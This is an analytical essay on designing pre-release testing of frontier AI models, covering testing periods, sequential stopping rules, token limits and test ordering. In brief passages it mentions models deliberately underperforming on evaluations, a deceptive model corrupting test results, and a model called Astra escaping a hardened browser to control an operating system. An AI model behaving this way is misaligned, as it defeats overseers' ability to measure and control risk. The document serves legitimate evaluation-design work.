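When the testing period is fixed, some of the pressure to shorten testing moves to the choice of its length. The Record reports that an earlier draft of the US order had a 90-day review, and that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days before the White House settled on 30. Nobody appears to have derived any of these numbers from how long particular tests take. It may still be better to argue about the length once, in public and before a particular launch is at stake, than to do so privately for every model.

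### What a fixed period can miss

Any fixed testing period will be too long for some models. Once Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken control of an operating system, more days of hacking tests could add little evidence about whether it had dangerous hacking skills. Those days might have helped OpenAI check its safeguards, but how long that task should take is a separate question. A slightly improved version of a weak model may not need four weeks either.

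A period that is too short does more harm. If the tests never flag an acceptable model, p after n clean days is

new p = p(1 − λ)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − λ)ⁿ)

Starting from 10 per cent, 20 clean days lower p to about 1.3 per cent when λ is 0.10. When λ is 0.017, as it might be for a danger that takes two months on average to surface, the same 20 days lower p only to 7.3 per cent. Three clean days achieve almost as much at the higher rate. So "20 business days of testing" can mean very different amounts of reassurance, and the number of days alone cannot tell anyone which they are getting. (How to choose the best length from λ, L and c is a separate calculation.)

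The formula even slightly overstates the value of fixed periods, because it treats every day of testing as equally informative. Many tests produce nothing until they are complete, so a 20-day period yields no result from an experiment that takes 25 days to build and run. Evaluators who know this will choose tests that fit the period, and they may end up covering the dangers that are quick to test for instead of those that matter most. Apollo's decision to give no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same conflict between a launch date and experiments that take time to develop.

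Days can also pass without any useful work. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, staff may study the new model, but the published rule doesn't require them to. If they don't, λ is zero for those two weeks and p is the same on day 14 as on day 1. The wait could still slow recursive self-improvement, which is its stated purpose, but the company would have learned nothing about the model from it.

Outsiders also cannot check that the wait took place. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see the relevant dates, and that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what is exempt safety work. The two are hard to separate even in good faith, since a better method for finding a model's errors may also help make the next model stronger.

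Evaluators can get more from the available days if they start long before any release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a six-person team from Apollo will spend four months working within OpenAI under an agreement signed in November 2026. The team will examine training and internal use as well as finished models. Such evaluators should already know the systems and have their tools running when a release candidate is ready, though they would still need some time with it.

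### A minimum period with a condition on results

The obvious fix is to require both a minimum period and a satisfactory result. Testing would last at least 20 working days, for example, and the developer could release the model only if the agreed tests were complete and all serious findings had been resolved.

Of the 1,000 imaginary models in the first section, 100 are dangerous. If a developer runs the same tests every day for 20 days and then releases every model regardless of the results, it will release all 100 dangerous ones. If it holds back every flagged model for further study, it will release the 748 models without a flag, only 12 of which are dangerous. But it will also hold back 164 acceptable models, about two thirds of those flagged. The rule must therefore allow testers to clear false alarms, or it will block many acceptable models.

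The condition helps much less with dangers that take longer to find. If λ is 0.017, 20 days of testing flag only 29 of the 100 dangerous models, and the other 71 satisfy a rule that requires no unresolved findings. The rule should therefore also list the tests that have to finish. If one of them needs 40 days, the minimum period for that model is effectively 40 days.

Several existing policies come close to this design. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This combines a minimum period with a condition, but the company alone decides whether it has met the condition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a condition without a minimum period, in which a model needs a safety review before it can advance from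 research to internal use and from there to external release. Reviewers can respond to evidence, which a fixed period alone does not allow, but a company under pressure can rush the review.

Amodei's proposed law would give outsiders more of the judgement. Besides the 60 to 90 days, it would require testing by government agencies or third parties that they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan depends on a regulator that nobody checks, and that large companies would shape rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. An appeal procedure and published criteria would partly answer his first objection.

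A rule with a condition also has to cover the case where the tests never finish. De Mooy wants government review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a defined legal power and state their basis for using it. This makes sense as a limit on a secretive agency. It would work badly for outside evaluators who rely on the developer for access, because the developer could use up the time by supplying a slow connection or a faulty checkpoint. For these evaluators, days without working access should not count toward the maximum. If the maximum expires before the tests finish, the default could be a restricted release, which would avoid both a full release and an indefinite hold.

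### When the period starts

A model keeps changing while people test it, so a rule that requires 20 days of testing is ambiguous unless the 20 days start from a specified checkpoint.

If the period starts at the first checkpoint, evaluators can begin early and build their tools while training continues. But the version they test may be weaker than the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even within a 20-business-day period. A developer could exploit the rule by registering a weak checkpoint early, continuing to train, and releasing a much stronger model on day 21. Wang's proposal would allow this unless the auditor also checked that the model in use matched the registered one. But registration would give outsiders a record of the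 starting date, which Anthropic's rule does not.

Starting the period from the final checkpoint ensures that evaluators test what the developer will release, but every change then restarts the period. Suppose testers find a fault on day 18 of 20 and the developer repairs it the same day. The developer must then wait until day 38. A rule with no condition on results would reward a developer that ignored the fault, or described its repair as a change to the product around the model, by letting it release on day 20.

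The word "final" is open to dispute. Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, but training has several phases, and a company could declare it finished while engineers were still adjusting the model. The wait would then overlap with work that had to happen anyway and add almost no delay. The company also decides whether a model advances the frontier, so a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done either, and the rule is only days old. But a law based on it would need to define when a model is final and when it advances the frontier.

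A third approach is to carry the period over to a new checkpoint that is similar enough to the old one. The EU Code has a comparable test for whole models, used to determine when a developer can forgo external evaluation of a particular risk. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score higher than a reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible or immaterial differences), or have known differences likely to increase the risk materially. The developer must also leave a wide margin for uncertainty.

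If a similarity rule compares each version only with the one before, a developer can game it by making ten minor improvements that add up to a major one without restarting the period. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. A rule for checkpoints could similarly compare each new checkpoint with the last one that evaluators fully tested. The comparison would still depend on benchmarks that a strong model may already have saturated, so a large gain in ability might not show.

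The American order has a further problem because its 30 days count back from the planned release date. If a developer replaces the checkpoint five days before that date, the government may get only five days with the version that will be released, after 25 days with an earlier one.

A workable compromise is to split the period. Evaluators could test for 20 working days in total, starting with an early checkpoint, but would have to spend at least the last five on the release candidate. A repair on day 18 would then restart only the five days, and testing would end on day 23 instead of day 38. A large jump in scores between the early checkpoint and the candidate would restart all 20. The five days are illustrative too, and are enough only if evaluators can rerun their most important tests in that time.

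## Stopping early within a single evaluation

However long the testing period, testers have to decide how many times to repeat each task. In a sequential design, they check results as they arrive and use them to decide when to stop. This can save many attempts, since it takes only a few to recognise a model that succeeds half the time. But the usual statistical methods assume that testers look at the results only once, so their stated error rates are wrong when testers check repeatedly.

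### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers commonly use a significance level of 5 per cent, meaning that if there is no real effect, they will report one only 5 per cent of the time. This holds if they choose the number of observations in advance and test once, at the end. If they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false positive.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the size of the problem for equally spaced looks. Two looks at the 5 per cent level give an 8 per cent chance of a false positive, five give about 14 per cent, and 20 give 25 per cent. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. (Five independent tests would give 23 per cent. Five looks give less because each one reuses the earlier data.)

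The same thing happens with AI leaderboards. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 per cent of runs.

Testers who stop as soon as a model looks dangerous will raise more false alarms, while those who stop as soon as it looks safe will miss more dangers. A developer with a launch date has a reason to stop as soon as the model looks safe.

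### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because it is unethical to keep giving patients a treatment that is clearly worse. Their main solution is the group sequential design, in which they plan several looks at the data and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would.

Pocock's version uses the same stricter significance level at every look. With five looks, testing at 1.58 per cent each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at the 5 per cent level in a single test, but it did not meet the stricter level, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

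Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a design that is very strict at early looks and less strict later. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares it with Pocock's design for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming significance level at the last look is about 4 per cent, so researchers who reach the end lose little by having looked earlier. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a conclusion at the end.

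AI testers can use either design by dividing their attempts into batches. Pocock's design suits expensive attempts that are likely to give a clear answer soon. O'Brien and Fleming's suits testers who expect to run the whole test and want to stop early only for overwhelming evidence. If access to the model is unreliable, testers can use a "spending function", which sets the significance level for each look according to how much of the data has arrived. This allows a look planned for the halfway point to take place when 53 per cent of the data has arrived.

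Clinical trials also stop for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues explain that this does not add false positives but makes it more likely that researchers will miss a real effect. In a test for danger, the effect is the dangerous capability, so stopping for futility makes testers more likely to miss it. Testers who want to do this need a separate limit on the chance of missing a danger.

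### Wald's test, step by step

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on industrial quality control in the 1940s, devised the sequential probability ratio test, which limits the probability of each type of error. Testers update a running score after every attempt, and they stop when it crosses one of two thresholds.

Suppose the test is a hacking task that the model either completes or fails. The testers consider a success rate of 2 per cent acceptable and one of 10 per cent dangerous. They will tolerate false alarms 5 per cent of the time and missed dangers 1 per cent of the time. (All four figures are illustrative.)

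A success is five times as likely from the dangerous model as from the acceptable one. A failure is slightly less likely from the dangerous model, by a factor of 0.90/0.98. The score adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

success: ln(0.10 / 0.02) = +1.609

failure: ln(0.90 / 0.98) = −0.085

The two error limits determine where the lines are:

stop for danger at ln(0.99 / 0.05) = 2.99

stop for safety at ln(0.01 / 0.95) = −4.55

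At 2.99, the dangerous model would be about 20 times as likely as the acceptable one to produce the results so far, and at −4.55 the acceptable model would be 95 times as likely to produce them. The safety line is further from zero because the testers tolerate fewer missed dangers than false alarms.

| Results so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 54 failures in a row | −4.60 | Stop for safety |
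| Second success on attempt 4 | 3.05 | Stop for danger |
| Second success on attempt 5 | 2.96 | Continue |
| Third success on attempt 24 | 3.04 | Stop for danger |
| 1 success and 73 failures | −4.61 | Stop for safety |

The test ends with the model cleared if it fails 54 times in a row, and with the model judged dangerous if it succeeds twice in the first four attempts. After a single success, the test continues, but the model then needs 19 more failures to be cleared.

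On average, the test takes about 42 attempts if the true rate is 10 per cent and about 85 if it is 2 per cent. The score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the stopping threshold, so the real error rates are slightly below the limits, at about 3 per cent for false alarms and just under 1 per cent for missed dangers.

A simpler rule would be to run 44 attempts and fail the model if any of them succeeds. A model with a 10 per cent success rate would pass about 1 per cent of the time (0.9⁴⁴), so the rule misses dangerous models no more often than Wald's test does. But a model with an acceptable 2 per cent rate would fail 59 per cent of the time. This rule makes sense only when one success is proof of danger, as when a model breaks into a hardened system through a flaw nobody knew about.

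A fixed-length test needs at least 127 attempts to meet both error limits, and it has to allow up to five successes. Wald's test therefore needs about a third fewer attempts on an acceptable model and two thirds fewer on a dangerous one.

The hardest choice is the dangerous rate. If attackers can try hundreds of times, 10 per cent is far too high. With a dangerous rate of 1 per cent and an acceptable rate of 0.1 per cent, clearing a model takes 504 failed attempts in a row instead of 54. Models that fall between the two rates are also hard to judge. When the dangerous rate is set at 10 per cent and a model's true rate is about 5 per cent, the score doesn't tend to rise or fall, so the test takes longest and the verdict is close to a coin toss. Testers can set a maximum number of attempts and send unresolved cases to experts, as long as they don't treat "unresolved" as "safe".

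The error limits apply to each task separately. If an acceptable model is tested on 20 tasks, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. Like the rule of three, the limits assume that attempts at a task are independent.

Using fewer attempts does not always save time. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, that testing in stages can take longer from start to finish. Suppose each attempt takes 24 hours, as in Anthropic's virus-shell task. Running 54 attempts one after another would take 54 days, while a developer with enough processors could run all 127 attempts of the fixed test in one day. Batches of 27 would be a reasonable compromise, since two clean batches would clear the model in two days. When delay is the main concern, testers should use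 the largest batches they can afford.

### Looking at any time

A group sequential design fixes in advance how many times testers will check the results, but testers may want to check results as they arrive, or may lose access to the model without warning. Anytime-valid methods keep their error rates no matter when testers check or stop. Most of them measure the evidence against a hypothesis as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against it.

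In the hacking example, let the gambler start with 1 unit and bet that the model's success rate is below 10 per cent. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, and each success multiplies it by 0.2. These are Wald's ratios turned upside down. If the true rate is exactly 10 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.90 × 1.089 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1

so the game is fair. If the model is more dangerous than that, the gambler loses money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the model is less dangerous.

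Under Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting money. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) explains that this limit covers the whole sequence of looks, so it holds no matter when or how often testers check. Testers who clear a model when the gambler reaches that multiple will clear at most 1 per cent of dangerous models. Clearing a model this way takes 55 straight failures, one more than in Wald's test.

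The method is most useful when testing ends unexpectedly. If the testers lose access after 30 straight failures, the gambler has about 12.9 units. With a dangerous model, the gambler would reach that total at most 7.8 per cent of the time (1 divided by 12.9). The testers can report this figure even though they had not planned to stop at 30. If they had planned exactly 30 attempts, the figure would have been 4.2 per cent, so the freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence somewhat.

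Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI evaluation. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to estimate a single model's error rate, and Khosravi and Huo use them to rank several models that answer the same questions.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule based on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure testers have not seen before. Testing ends when an upper bound on this chance drops below a chosen limit. The chance falls as testers discover more kinds of failure, so methods for estimating a fixed quantity do not work.

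In a test on records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the rule needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, the number of carefully checked labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. This is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, which also covers only the kinds of task that testers sample and does not distinguish trivial new failures from catastrophic ones.

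### What should end the test

Even with a valid method for checking results repeatedly, testers still need to decide what to look for. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes six criteria for ending an evaluation. These were developed for comparing and scoring models in general, and some suit tests for danger better than others.

| Criterion | The test ends when | Use in a test for danger |
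|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The difference between two models is statistically significant | Can show that a new model is more capable than an old one, which may not matter if both are harmless |
| Equivalence margin | The difference between two models falls within a chosen margin | Can support relying on an older model's assessment |
| Precision | The interval around a model's score is narrow enough | Gives a good estimate, but may waste attempts on an obvious case |
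| Threshold crossing | The score is confidently above or below a set level | Answers the question directly |
| Futility | A meaningful difference has become unlikely | Needs its own limit on missed dangers |
| Diminishing returns | More attempts would add little precision | May end the test while the question is still open |

Threshold crossing usually suits a release decision best, and Wald's test is one way to apply it. Testers may also need a precise score if they want to compare it with those of later models.

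Arviv and colleagues tried their framework on public results from 206 models that process both images and text. Accepting an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way cut the evaluation cost by 80 per cent. In a comparison of 1,000 pairs of strong models, they could distinguish 55 per cent of the pairs using a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, and 76 per cent using the sequential method, which asks more questions about close pairs. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set of questions. Testers should likewise expect savings mostly in clear cases. A model close to a danger threshold, where the decision needs the most care, may take as long to test as before.

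The paper uses Pocock's method, which requires a planned number of looks, as Khosravi and Huo point out. Testers may stop at any planned look without losing the statistical guarantee, but they can't add looks, even if the result is almost significant. The paper's claim that users can stop for any reason is therefore too broad.

### The UK institute's stopping tool

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool called optstop for deciding when an evaluation has repeated a task enough times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works and how well it performed in tests.

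The tool estimates a model's score and puts a credible interval around it, by default one that should contain the true value with 97 per cent probability. It does this both for each question and for a group of questions, such as one model's results on one benchmark. Three rules determine when it stops:

- Under the interval-width rule, it stops when the interval is narrower than a target. In the main experiment this was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 percentage points either way.
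- Under the stabilisation rule, it stops when the interval has almost ceased to shrink. This is a fallback for noisy results that might never reach the target.
- Under the caution rule, it demands more evidence when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent. It multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

The main experiment had nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with about 200 questions repeated ten times each. The evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped it, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and full versions of the same run.

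The tool would have stopped early in every setting, saving between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials. The score differed from the full run's by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. This is good evidence that many ordinary benchmarks repeat their questions more often than necessary.

The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, where a single rare success may be the most important result. The lowest success rate in the pass-or-fail settings was about 5 per cent, so the experiment never triggered the caution rule. The stabilisation rule would not have ended any of the nine runs at its default strictness.

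An appendix tests the caution rule separately, on artificial data. In one case, the true success rate was 0.65 per cent. Without the rule, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 per cent. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 per cent. The rule helped, but this test applied it to any estimate below 10 per cent, whereas the released tool applies it only below 1 per cent. If the tool compares that same estimate with its cut-off, the default setting would not have prevented the early stop, because 2.7 per cent is above 1 per cent. Testers looking for rare successes should consider raising the cut-off.

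In another simulation, the intervals contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time, when they should have done so 94 per cent of the time. Pilditch acknowledges this and presents the tool as guaranteeing narrow intervals rather than a particular error rate.

The tool makes no correction for repeated looks at the data because it uses Bayesian statistics. Under Bayes' rule, a probability depends only on the starting assumptions and the data, so the reason for stopping makes no difference. This is also true of p, the probability that a model is dangerous, so a developer can update it every day without a correction. But the result is only as good as the starting assumptions, and a developer that sets p too low at the beginning will stop too early even if it updates correctly. Wald's test and the betting methods need no starting probability, which makes them useful when a developer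 and its critics disagree about p.

The optstop tool ends a test once the score is precise enough, regardless of the downside of delay or the decision the score is meant to inform. It would stop at an interval of 1 to 5.9 per cent, even though the success rate could still be above or below an acceptable 2 per cent. It would continue at an interval of 40 to 60 per cent, even though the model is already far above any danger threshold in the example. A rule that weighed another day of testing against the harm it might prevent would treat these cases differently.

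### Fewer repetitions, longer attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can spend on a single attempt. A higher limit gives the model time to explore, notice mistakes and try another approach. AISI has found that many limits are now too low, especially for newer models.

The first evidence came from hacking tasks that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models could make good use of token limits 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million.

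*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work in June to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens. Newer models usually gained more from the larger limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the findings. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

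The token limit also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models on hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

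No stopping rule for repetitions can correct for a token limit that is too low. Suppose a model needs 20 million tokens to complete a dangerous task, but the testers allow only 2 million per attempt, so it fails every time. After 54 failures, testers using Wald's test will clear the model with a nominal 1 per cent risk of missing a danger, and more repetitions will only make them more confident in the wrong answer. Their conclusion holds for a model limited to 2 million tokens, but an attacker can pay for more.

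Many short attempts cannot always replace one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens among parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and least well on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work in a persistent environment, as in software engineering.

Testers can therefore often cut repetitions safely, but cutting the length of each attempt can hide the capability they are looking for. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the announcement of optstop, notes that evaluators can use the computing power they save where it is more useful. With the average saving of 81 per cent in the main experiment, testers could make each attempt about five times as long using the same total number of tokens. Long hacking tests may allow smaller savings, though, because McFadyen and colleagues ran only five attempts per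 task in each condition, while the main experiment repeated each question ten times.

Longer attempts are not always expensive. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 54 attempts at one task would cost about $540, and 54 attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in the later study would cost about $38,000. A large developer can easily afford this, so time and access to the model are more likely obstacles.

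Longer runs don't help on every task. On a benchmark of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks longer runs help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In the hacking tests, the model got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, which is realistic for many attacks on computers but not for work in biology.

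A sensible procedure is to settle the length of each attempt first. Testers can run a few attempts with a very high limit and note when the successes occur. If some come shortly before the limit, it is probably still too low. Once raising the limit stops producing new successes, testers can fix it and use a sequential rule to decide how often to repeat the task. AISI is developing a similar check, which it calls a minimum informative budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make performance level off, so before setting the limit, testers should make sure that nothing else is holding the model back.

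For the longest tasks, testers may run out of tokens before performance levels off. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour and billions for work that takes a week. If performance is still rising at the highest token limit testers can afford, no number of failures at that limit can rule out the capability.

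## Which tests to run first and what should trigger the next

Developers can't run every test on every model, so they have to use the results of quick early tests to decide whether the slower ones are necessary. How well this works depends on the order of the tests and on which results trigger the next stage.

### Triggers in current practice

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may exempt models below a set amount of training computation from a testing campaign, unless a model has a worrying speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences.

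For other models, testers can stop if a comparison shows that the new model is clearly weaker than an earlier one that was safe without safeguards. Otherwise, they test it for bottleneck skills, which attackers need and usually lack. If the model can supply every bottleneck skill that experts have identified, the developer may simulate an attack or add safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic made comparisons like these for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, and it kept the protections it used for Opus 4.8. In hacking tests, Opus 5 performed between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Comparisons save time, but if the developer underestimated the older model, it will probably underestimate the new one too.

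Several things besides a high score can trigger further testing. The Forum reports that many developers may decide in advance to test more fully after a set amount of improvement or a set period of time, even when a model seems far from dangerous. A new kind of ability may also need expert attention, because existing benchmarks may not measure it. Even an unexpectedly low score can justify a closer look, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

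The companies' own frameworks leave more to judgement. OpenAI includes a minor update in its testing if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but someone has to run at least a quick test to notice the rise. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model if the version is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It may use light versions of its early-warning tests to check the second condition.

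An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a preliminary assessment followed by a comprehensive one. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

### The ordering rule

Suppose a developer has two tests: a one-day automated screen that catches 30 per cent of dangerous models, and a ten-day expert exercise that catches 60 per cent. An alarm from either one ends the series. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so the exercise catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models that the screen misses.

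If the model is dangerous and the screen comes first, testing takes one day plus, 70 per cent of the time, another ten:

1 + 0.70 × 10 = 8 days on average

If the exercise comes first, the average is

10 + 0.40 × 1 = 10.4 days

The same comparison works for any two tests. Let the tests take t₁ and t₂ days and catch a dangerous model with probabilities d₁ and d₂. Starting with test 1 takes t₁ + (1 − d₁)t₂ days on average, and starting with test 2 takes t₂ + (1 − d₂)t₁. Test 1 should go first when its total is smaller, which simplifies to

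d₁ / t₁ > d₂ / t₂

The developer should rank tests by dividing each one's chance of detecting a problem by the number of days it takes. The screen scores 0.30 per day and the exercise 0.06. Even if the ten-day exercise were certain to detect a problem, it would score only 0.10 and should still come second.

The rule also holds for longer series. Swapping two neighbouring tests does not change the average time spent on the other tests, so swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order shortens the overall average. Repeating these swaps eventually produces the full ranking.

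Running the tests in the right order saves less time than the example suggests. Together, the two tests catch 72 per cent of dangerous models in either order, and an acceptable model that raises no alarm always takes 11 days. If p is 10 per cent, putting the screen first saves only about a quarter of a day per model on average. A short screen saves much more time if weak models can skip the exercise, but that is riskier.

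The ranking assumes that all the dangers begin at release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by attackers with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so tests for it can wait until shortly before release. An ability to act autonomously or to deceive evaluators can matter much earlier. Testers have a good reason to check for deception first, even if the test is slow, because a deceptive model could make all their later results unreliable.

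### Tests that miss the same dangers

It is often wrong to assume that two tests miss problems independently. If testers give a model too few tokens in both tests, or if the model deliberately underperforms in both, the second test will probably miss whatever the first one missed.

In the extreme case, the screen catches only dangerous models that the exercise would have caught anyway. The average times are still 8 and 10.4 days, but the two tests together catch 60 per cent of dangerous models instead of 72. Of every 70 dangerous models that pass the screen, the exercise catches 30, or 43 per cent. The screen still finds some dangerous models sooner, but the campaign catches no more of them than the exercise would alone.

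With three or more tests, overlap can also change the best order. Suppose the developer adds another one-day screen that catches 25 per cent of dangerous models, all of which the original screen also catches. At 0.25 per day, it ranks well above the expert exercise. But once a model has passed the original screen, running the new one wastes a day because it can't find anything more. After each pass, testers should update the ranking using each remaining test's chance of catching what the earlier tests missed. This rule of thumb does not always give the shortest average time when tests overlap.

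Overlap between tests matters for choosing them as well as for ordering them. If the screen and the exercise caught entirely different models, together they would catch 90 per cent. A mediocre test that fails for different reasons than the other tests can therefore add more than a better test that shares their weaknesses.

### Running tests in parallel

The developer could also start both tests on the same day. Testing a dangerous model would then take 7.3 days on average, compared with 8 in the best sequence, and testing an acceptable one would take 10 days instead of 11. The savings grow when a campaign has several long tests. Running three ten-day exercises at the same time takes 10 days instead of 30. When calendar time is the main concern, parallel testing is better than any sequence as long as the tests don't slow each other down. But the developer has to pay for some work that an early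 alarm would have made unnecessary.

Developers can also prepare safeguards while they test. Under OpenAI's framework, staff start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a capability level, before the company formally decides that it has. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may install safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then finish the detailed assessments during a limited release.

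A shortage of staff is one of several obstacles to running tests in parallel. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluations also take up the time of the developer's own employees, who have to set up secure access, and that few of them may have experience with this. Standard terms and a dedicated liaison would help, but a biologist still can't take part in two exercises at once.

A shared connection of the kind testers described to Axios can remove the benefit of running tests in parallel. Suppose two tests would each take ten days with the whole connection. If they run at the same time and share it equally, both finish on day 20. If they run one after the other, the first finishes on day 10 and the second on day 20. Parallel testing then delays the first result and saves no time overall, so the order of the tests matters again.

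Security requirements can also hold up tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work with its most capable models. In mid-August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

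If the release candidate arrives late, say ten days before launch, tests that could have started weeks apart will need the same people and access at once.

Parallel testing also makes it harder to use what one test shows to design the next. For example, bottleneck tests can show which attack is worth simulating. A sensible compromise is to test different areas, such as biology and hacking, at the same time, but to run the tests within each area in order from cheapest to most expensive.

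### How errors add up

Any stage can give a wrong result, and the consequences depend on what an alarm or a pass triggers. Suppose a campaign has five independent stages, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm stops the release. An acceptable model has a 77 per cent chance of passing all five (0.95⁵), so the campaign stops 23 per cent of acceptable models, even with careful control of errors within each evaluation.

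It is better to let an early alarm trigger a closer test than to demand stronger evidence before any stage raises an alarm, because the developer would then miss more dangers. If the closer test also has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the five stages together stop only about 1.2 per cent of acceptable models. If each closer test takes five days, this adds about 1.25 days to the average acceptable model's campaign. Because the closer test can miss dangers too, a model that passes it should go on to the remaining stages rather than straight to release.

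A developer can take precautions while it waits for confirmation. When early results for Astra raised concern in August, OpenAI continued its own assessment and planned tests with government agencies and outside organisations. Meanwhile, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

If passing the one-day screen were enough for release, 70 per cent of dangerous models would get through. If models also had to pass the expert exercise, that would fall to 28 per cent. A model should therefore skip later tests only if its screening score is well below the level that would cause concern.

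To see how much a wide margin can help, suppose dangerous models average 70 on a screen and acceptable models average 40. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As before, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous.

| Models skip later tests if they score below | Dangerous models that skip | Acceptable models that need more testing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 21 |
| 50 | 2 | 143 |

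Lowering the mark from 60 to 50 prevents 14 wrong clearances but sends 122 more acceptable models to the expert exercise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much would be lost through a missed danger or through delay. The Frontier Model Forum uses similar reasoning to support relying on comparisons only when a model is far from a danger threshold, because even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion there. Close to the threshold, a small improvement on a benchmark could matter.

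In practice, developers don't know what scores dangerous models would get. They also can't learn how many dangers a screening test misses if they never look further at the models that pass. OpenAI's framework calls for periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests. It would help to choose some models for these deep dives at random from those with reassuring scores. Evidence would still accumulate slowly, because even a busy developer releases only a handful of major models a year.

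### Testing checkpoints during training

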